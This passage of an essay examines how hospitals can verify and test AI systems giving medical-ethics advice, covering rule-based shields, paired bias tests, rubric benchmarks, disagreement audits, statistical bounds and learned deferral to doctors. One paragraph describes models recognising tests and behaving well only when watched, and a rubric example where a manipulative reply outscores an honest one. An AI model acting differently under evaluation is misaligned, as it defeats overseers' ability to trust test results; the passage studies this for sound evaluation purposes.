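| Violations in the log | 0 | 0 |
| Competent refusals overridden | 0 | 10 |

Ten people receive treatment against their will, although the log correctly shows perfect compliance. A model checker would also correctly confirm that the system never treats a patient who refuses and whom the classifier marks as competent.

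A 10% error rate doesn't require a bad classifier. The European Court of Human Rights expects a refusal to be free, informed, clear, specific and current. If a separate classifier recognises each of these five conditions correctly 98% of the time, and their errors are independent, the system recognises a valid refusal with probability

$$0.98^5 \approx 0.90$$

The check can still reduce harm if the policy and the classifier make different mistakes. Suppose the policy on its own would override 40 of the 100 refusals. If their errors are independent, the classifier would misjudge 10% of those 40 patients, and the system would override four refusals. But both may have learned from the same records, in which doctors took an unusual refusal as a sign of confusion. Then the ten patients whom the classifier misjudges may all be among the 40, and the system would override ten refusals instead of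 four.

The published experiments mostly avoid this problem. In the submarine game, the learner had to work from the screen image, while the shield read the oxygen level and the number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. A hospital cannot read a patient's capacity directly in this way. Even in Pac-Man, the agent with both safeguards ate one ghost, because it collided with the ghost just as it ate the pellet that makes ghosts edible.

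How a rule handles missing information also matters. A programmer could forbid treatment if the patient has refused and is competent, or forbid it if the patient has refused, unless she lacks capacity. The two versions are equivalent when the information is complete. But the fax to the duty judge in Madrid reported a refusal with no information about the patient's ability to decide. The first version would have allowed the transfusions, and the second would have forbidden them. Neither matches the European Court's standard, under which doctors must first make reasonable efforts to resolve the doubt, so a rule that met this standard would also have to require asking for the patient's file.

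### Checking text and checking orders

Some recent work verifies systems that learn from data. *Formal Raising* (2026) proposes verifying ethical properties throughout a system's development. It describes how Priya and Rao applied automated theorem proving to a loan-prediction system and to COMPAS, a program that estimates whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Such systems return a score or a category, which is fairly easy to express in logic, unlike the prose a language model returns.

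A shield can correct a learner's choices without access to the learner's inner workings, so in principle the same arrangement would suit a language model. The model could draft several replies and rank them, and the shield could release the highest-ranked reply that passes the check. But each reply would first have to be described in the rule's terms, which is difficult. In Dyoub and colleagues' training cases, the facts already included whether an answer spread a false belief or exploited emotions. For a language model, another learned model would probably have to make those judgements, because a reply can pressure a patient to accept treatment without containing any word that a rule could list. That second model would make errors like the capacity classifier's.

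Rules are easier to apply when a language model acts through hospital software. An order for two units of red cells lists the patient and the product, and a check can compare both with the refusals on file before the blood bank receives the order. This check would have caught an order for Pindo Mulla if La Paz had been able to read her registered directive. It would not detect the model persuading a doctor to place the order instead.

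## Testing learned behaviour and handing doubtful cases to people

A hospital can test a language model by giving it cases and examining its answers, even though nobody can read the model's norms from its internal numbers and proofs about the prose it writes are a long way off. Judging the answers requires a standard, which is hard to find in ethics because experts disagree and recorded decisions may be wrong. One way around this problem is to compare the model's answers with one another.

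### Changing one detail

A paired test presents two versions of a case that differ in a single detail. If the detail is irrelevant, the system should give the same advice both times. If it is decisive, the advice should change. A tester could alter the refusal of blood in Madrid like this:

| Change to the case | Should the advice change? |
|---|---|
| The patient is rich instead of poor | No |
| Her reason for refusing is personal instead of religious | No |
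| She is delirious, and has never refused blood before | Yes |
| She has since agreed to a transfusion | Yes |

A hospital needs to test with both kinds of pair, because a system that recommends a transfusion for every patient never changes its advice and so would pass the tests on income and religion.

In 2025 Omar, Soffer and colleagues tested whether irrelevant details about patients changed language models' medical recommendations. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, they took 1,000 emergency cases, gave each 32 patient backgrounds without changing the clinical facts, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations from nine models. The models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further tests for low-income ones. They also more often directed patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent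 care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports a six- to sevenfold difference in mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ subgroups, and that the patterns held in all nine models.

A difference between two answers doesn't show which one is wrong. The models may have ordered too many scans for rich patients or too few for poor ones. Omar and colleagues therefore used two baselines, doctors' own answers and a version of each case with no background on the patient (Healthcare Innovation, *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study*, 2025).

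Some answers also change at random, because a language model can respond differently to the same prompt. Suppose a tester gives a model 1,000 pairs, each with a rich and a poor patient. In 60 pairs it recommends a scan only for the rich patient, and in 20 only for the poor one. If the 80 changes were random, they would split about 40 to 40, and a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 tests. The model evidently favours rich patients, even though it treats both alike in 92% of pairs.

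Someone has to decide which details the test should treat as irrelevant. Homelessness is no reason to order a mental health assessment, but it may be a good reason not to send a patient home with a wound that needs daily cleaning. Passing the test is also weaker evidence than failing it, because income was given explicitly in these cases. A model may infer a real patient's income from her address or insurance, much as the program at St George's inferred race from surnames.

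Changing one attribute at a time can miss a bias against a combination of attributes, such as one against Black women. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, therefore examined combinations of sex and race in emergency triage. They found that language models coped better than conventional machine learning with missing data and a changed mix of patients, so a hospital that rejected the models for their bias would lose that advantage. Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, varied both the patient's background and the amount of clinical detail in 100 emergency cases, which can test whether models rely more on background when given less clinical detail.

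Better prompts help to some extent. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that prompting reduced bias in 67% of cases for GPT-4o, one of the models Omar and colleagues tested.

### Familiar cases with a decisive change

Soffer, Sorin and colleagues (2025) took puzzles and ethics cases that had probably appeared many times in language models' training data, and changed details that should have changed the answer. In one old puzzle, a boy is injured in a car crash with his father, and a surgeon refuses to operate on him because "he's my son". The surgeon is the boy's mother. The researchers rewrote the puzzle to state that the surgeon was the boy's father, but some models still answered that the surgeon was his mother.

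In the original version of one medical example, religious parents refused a life-saving transfusion for their child. In the altered version, the parents had already agreed to it, but many models still recommended overriding their refusal, according to Mount Sinai.

The original case would not have exposed this fault, because overriding the parents is the standard answer to it. A tester who recorded only whether the child received blood would also have missed the fault, since a transfusion is right in both versions. The mistake was in the steps the models recommended, which could send a hospital to court against parents who had agreed to the transfusion.

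The researchers chose cases likely to mislead a model, so their results don't show how often models make this mistake with ordinary patients. Newer models may also do better. But the experiment is a good reason to distrust a high score on textbook dilemmas. A Jehovah's Witness refusing blood is one of the most familiar of these dilemmas, and a model could have memorised the usual answer without connecting it to the patient's consent.

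### Scoring against experts' criteria

A system can respond to all the right details and still give bad advice. Rubric scoring tests for this by checking each reply against criteria that experts wrote for that case. The best-known medical example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, which cover 26 specialties and 49 languages.

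Each criterion carries positive or negative points, and the score is

$$\frac{\text{points for all the criteria that the reply meets}}{\text{total of the positive points available}}$$

An invented rubric scores replies to a competent patient who wants to stop dialysis. A reply earns 8 points for telling her that the decision is hers, 7 for explaining what will happen without dialysis and 5 for offering relief of her symptoms. It loses 6 for frightening her with an exaggerated claim. A reply that does all four scores 14/20, or 70%. An honest reply that leaves out the explanation scores 13/20, or 65%. The manipulative reply scores higher because the explanation earns more points than the exaggerated claim loses.

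One alternative is to fail any reply that breaks a single criterion. Xiong, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Exploring the medical ethical limitations of GPT-4 in clinical decision-making scenarios*, which tested GPT-4 in May 2024. A clinician and an ethicist assessed each reply using two questions for each of Beauchamp and Childress's four principles, and a reply passed only if all eight answers were "yes". GPT-4 passed 86% of the time overall, but only 60% on organ transplantation and 60% on public resources. Each topic had only four or five cases, so the difference could be chance. The rule prevents trade-offs, but it suits dilemmas poorly because the raters must decide what it means to satisfy two conflicting principles.

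HealthBench covers ethics only indirectly. None of its seven themes or five scoring dimensions is specifically about ethics, but one theme tests whether a model asks for missing context, as the duty judge in Madrid needed to do. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that the best average score had doubled within a year, but that models were still unreliable at seeking context and in emergencies. Their worst-case performance, which matters more than the average to a patient who asks only once, was a third lower than their average.

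A successor, HealthBench Professional, followed in April 2026. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in OpenAI's product for clinicians and 48.1 without it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, and replies written by doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. However, Becker's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* points out that OpenAI built the test and ran it on its own models. About a third of the examples came from doctors looking for weaknesses in models, and the hardest conversations appeared 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would, so the scores don't describe everyday use.

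Another benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *Healthcare & Medical Index*, combines tests of medical knowledge, diagnosis, medication management and handling long patient records, among other things. Its published list of capabilities doesn't mention ethics, so the index is little help to a hospital choosing an ethics adviser.

### Sixty dilemmas without an answer key

Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, published in October, dispensed with right answers altogether. They wrote 60 dilemmas, with a median length of 18 words, and asked five models to endorse or reject a proposed action in each. They put every question to each model three times:

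| Model | "Yes" answers | Same answer all three times | Median stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.4% | 85% | 0.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.4% | 100% | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 | 38.9% | 95% | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.9% | 90% | 0.95 |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.7% | 100% | 0.80 |

Claude declined to answer one dilemma. On the other 59, two models gave the same answer 79.0% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. About 36.5% of the answers were "yes", so two models that answered at random in those proportions would agree on $0.365^2 + 0.635^2$, or 53.6%, of cases. Fleiss' kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to full agreement the models covered:

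$$\kappa = \frac{0.790 - 0.536}{1 - 0.536} \approx 0.55$$

Mitsuyama and colleagues call this moderate agreement and caution that it doesn't establish correctness. But if each dilemma has one right answer, the disagreements imply a minimum error rate. In 19 cases one model disagreed with the other four, so at least one answer was wrong in each. In eight cases the models split three to two, so at least two answers were wrong in each. At least 35 of the 295 answers were therefore wrong, or 12%. The error rate could be as high as 88% if the majority was wrong in every split case and all five models were wrong in the 32 cases where they agreed.

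Repeatability has the same limitation. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to nine of the 60 dilemmas, so it must have been wrong at least once on each of those nine. Llama-3-8B never changed an answer, but it was the only model to disagree with the others in 13 of the 19 cases, and it may have been consistently right or consistently wrong.

Models that give the same answer may justify it differently. In two of the seven unanimous "no" cases that the researchers examined, the models' main justifications differed materially. The dilemmas were also too short to resemble a real consultation, no trained ethicist took part, and newer models have replaced all five.

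Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement between people who reached their views separately. In *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians*, three models answered 1,248 questions that they had written themselves, and 12 doctors each answered about a tenth of them. Models agreed with one another 76.8% of the time, doctors with one another 55.9%, and doctors with models 57.9%. The models may have found better answers, but they may also have learned from much the same text, so a hospital that asks a second model for a second opinion may not get an independent one.

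### What a clean record proves

Suppose a hospital can recognise violations of a norm, such as advice to treat a competent patient who has refused, and a system passes $n$ independent tests without committing one. If its true violation rate is $p$, the chance of such a record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

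A system that passed 69 tests, as many as METHAD had cases, could still violate the norm up to about 4.3% of the time. To lower that bound to 1 in 10,000, the hospital would need about 30,000 passes without a violation. A single violation would raise the bound to about $4.7/n$ for $n$ tests, so the hospital would need about 47,000 tests to reach 1 in 10,000.

The bound holds only for the mix of cases in the test. If 3% of patients competently refuse treatment, 1,000 random cases include about 30 refusals. If the system makes no errors in the test, the bound on its error rate is 0.3% overall but about 10% for patients who refuse. Lowering that to 1% would take 300 refusals, which the hospital could write itself or find among 10,000 random cases. Testers who include only cases on which experts agree learn nothing about the disputed ones.

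Independent test cases are just as important. Ten versions of one case are not ten independent tests, because a model that handles one version well will probably handle the others well. The 1.7 million recommendations that Omar and colleagues collected all came from 1,000 cases. Scorers also make mistakes, and if they miss half of all violations, the bound doubles to $6/n$.

The calculation fails if a model recognises tests. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it thought it was being tested. If a model broke a norm in 5% of real cases but never in a case it took for a test, it would pass 30,000 tests as easily as 30. This can happen without any intent to deceive. The models that Dubiński and colleagues trained on insecure code passed the usual tests but misbehaved when a question resembled their training data. Hospitals can reduce the problem by running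 a system on real requests and scoring its advice without showing it to staff, which also gives the right mix of cases.

### A threshold for asking

No practical number of tests will cover every patient, so a system also needs a way to defer, or hand a case to a person. The simplest is a confidence threshold. Let a wrong answer cost 1 and a doctor's time cost $c$. If $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that answer $y$ is right in situation $x$, the system should defer when

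$$\max_y\, p(y \mid x) < 1 - c$$

Suppose a mistake counts as a loss of 1 and asking a doctor as a loss of 0.1. The system should then answer only when it is at least 90% sure. If it is 85% sure that a patient has capacity, its expected loss is 0.15 if it answers and 0.10 if it asks, so it asks. If wrongly overriding a refusal counts as a loss of 10, the system needs to be 99% sure that the patient lacks capacity before it recommends treatment.

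The rule works only if the probabilities are accurate, and a language model's stated confidence may not be. With a 90% threshold in the October audit, Gemini would have answered at least half the time and Claude at most half the time. Yet only Gemini changed some of its answers when asked again. The audit had no answer key, so we can't tell which model should have deferred more.

### When the person would do better

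A fixed threshold also treats the doctor as equally reliable on every question. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) drop this assumption in *Predict Responsibly*, where the system learns when to defer by comparing its own mistakes with those of the person who would take over. For case $i$, let $\hat{y}_i$ be the system's answer, $d_i$ the doctor's and $y_i$ the right one. Let $s_i$ be 1 if the system defers and 0 if it answers, and let $\gamma$ be the cost of the doctor's time. Training minimises

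$$\sum_i \Big[(1-s_i)\,\ell(\hat{y}_i, y_i) + s_i\big(\ell(d_i, y_i) + \gamma\big)\Big]$$

If the doctor's time is free, the best policy is to defer whenever she is at least as likely to be right as the system's best answer:

$$P(d = y \mid x) \;\ge\; \max_y\, P(y \mid x)$$

The rule can reach a different decision from a 90% threshold:

| Question | System is right | Doctor is right | 90% threshold | Learned deferral |
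|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this confused patient have capacity? | 80% | 95% | Ask | Ask |
| Is this old advance directive legally valid? | 80% | 70% | Ask | Answer |

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give a practical way to learn this rule. They add "defer" to the list of possible answers and train on the penalty

$$-\ln p_{y}(x) \;-\; \mathbf{1}[d = y]\,\ln p_{\text{defer}}(x)$$

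where $\mathbf{1}[d = y]$ is 1 if the doctor was right and 0 otherwise. Every example pushes the system towards the right answer, and the examples that the doctor got right also push it towards deferring. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the result approaches the best policy.

For ethical questions, the correct label $y$ is hard to find. If the hospital uses the doctors' own decisions as labels, the doctors are right by definition and the system learns to defer every case to them. The hospital needs a separate standard, such as verdicts from an ethics committee that had the full file and enough time, but few hospitals have many such verdicts.

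### Asking when plausible norms disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) need no such standard in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, because their system aims only to act as the expert would. It considers many possible policies that the expert might be following and updates their probabilities as it watches her. At each step it keeps a set $\Pi$ of the policies that are still plausible, and takes action $a$ by itself with probability

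$$\pi_{\text{system}}(a \mid x) = \min_{\pi \in \Pi} \pi(a \mid x)$$

These minimums usually add up to less than 1. The system uses the remaining probability to ask the expert, and she chooses the action.

Take the ten honoured refusals by Jehovah's Witnesses, which fitted both "honour competent refusals" and "defer to religious belief". Suppose both policies are still plausible, and a patient with no religion refuses blood:

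| Action | "Honour competent refusals" | "Defer to religious belief" | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Try to change her mind | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The minimums add up to 0.3, so the system asks with probability 0.7. For another Jehovah's Witness, both policies might give the same probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1. The minimums would then add up to 1, and the system would not ask. It therefore asks mostly about cases that distinguish one norm from another, and each answer makes some policies less plausible.

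As long as the expert's real policy is in the plausible set, the system is never more likely to take an action by itself than she would be to take it. Cohen and colleagues prove that events unlikely with the expert in charge remain fairly unlikely with the imitator, and that it quickly comes to ask fewer questions. This is a strong guarantee for tasks like setting the sepsis doctor's hourly doses, where plain copying can drift into unfamiliar states. But the theory requires the system to track a vast set of possible policies, which no real computer can do exactly. A hospital might instead train several networks and ask a doctor when they disagree. If all of them had learned to look for the words "Jehovah's Witness", they would agree about the patient with no religion, and the system would not ask. The method also reproduces the expert's mistakes, because her behaviour is its only standard.

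### Cases that never reach a person

Deferral helps only if a system is uncertain when it is likely to be wrong. Many learners become more confident as a case gets more extreme, even if their training examples included nothing like it. In the small map used to explain METHAD, a total of 1.5 gave an output of 0.82 in favour of treatment. A new therapy with an exceptionally large benefit might raise the total to 4 and the output to 0.98, although no example had shown how to weigh a refusal against a benefit that large. A runtime check can catch some of these cases by referring them to a doctor whenever the patient's capacity is unrecorded, however confident the system is.

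Wrong labels cause a similar failure. Clinicians at the invented hospital overlooked 120 patients in group B who needed a specialist, and the system learned to copy the clinicians' decisions perfectly. Nothing in its training would make its predictions for those patients uncertain, so it would not defer them to a person.

Deferral can also be unfair when the system correctly identifies doubtful cases. Suppose it was trained on fewer patients from group B, and defers 40% of them compared with 10% of group A. The answers it gives may be equally accurate for both groups, so checking only those answers would miss the problem. But patients in group B are four times as likely to have to wait for a doctor, perhaps at night when only one is on duty. Hospitals should therefore compare deferral rates and waiting times as well as accuracy, and test the final decisions, including those made by doctors.

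### Reviewers who agree too easily

The person reviewing a doubtful case may simply approve what the system suggests. Psychologists call this automation bias, and Mitsuyama and colleagues cite evidence of it in clinical decision support. In one experiment they cite, Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave doctors chest X-rays with diagnostic advice. The doctors diagnosed less accurately when the advice was wrong, whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert.

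Suppose a system defers 100 cases to a doctor and shows her its best guess for each, and 40 of the guesses are wrong. Deciding alone, she would make 15 mistakes. If she accepts 60% of the wrong guesses, she makes at least 24. The hospital would do better to hide the guess until she has recorded her own decision. The October audit didn't measure how models' advice affects doctors, and Mitsuyama and colleagues call for prospective studies of this. Until those exist, nobody knows the error rate of having a doctor review every doubtful case.

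Reviewers also need time and information. The anaesthetists in Madrid did defer to a judge, but their fax left out much of what the judge needed, which the patient herself could have supplied. A system that hands over a case should send the full file, with a note of what is missing and who could supply it.
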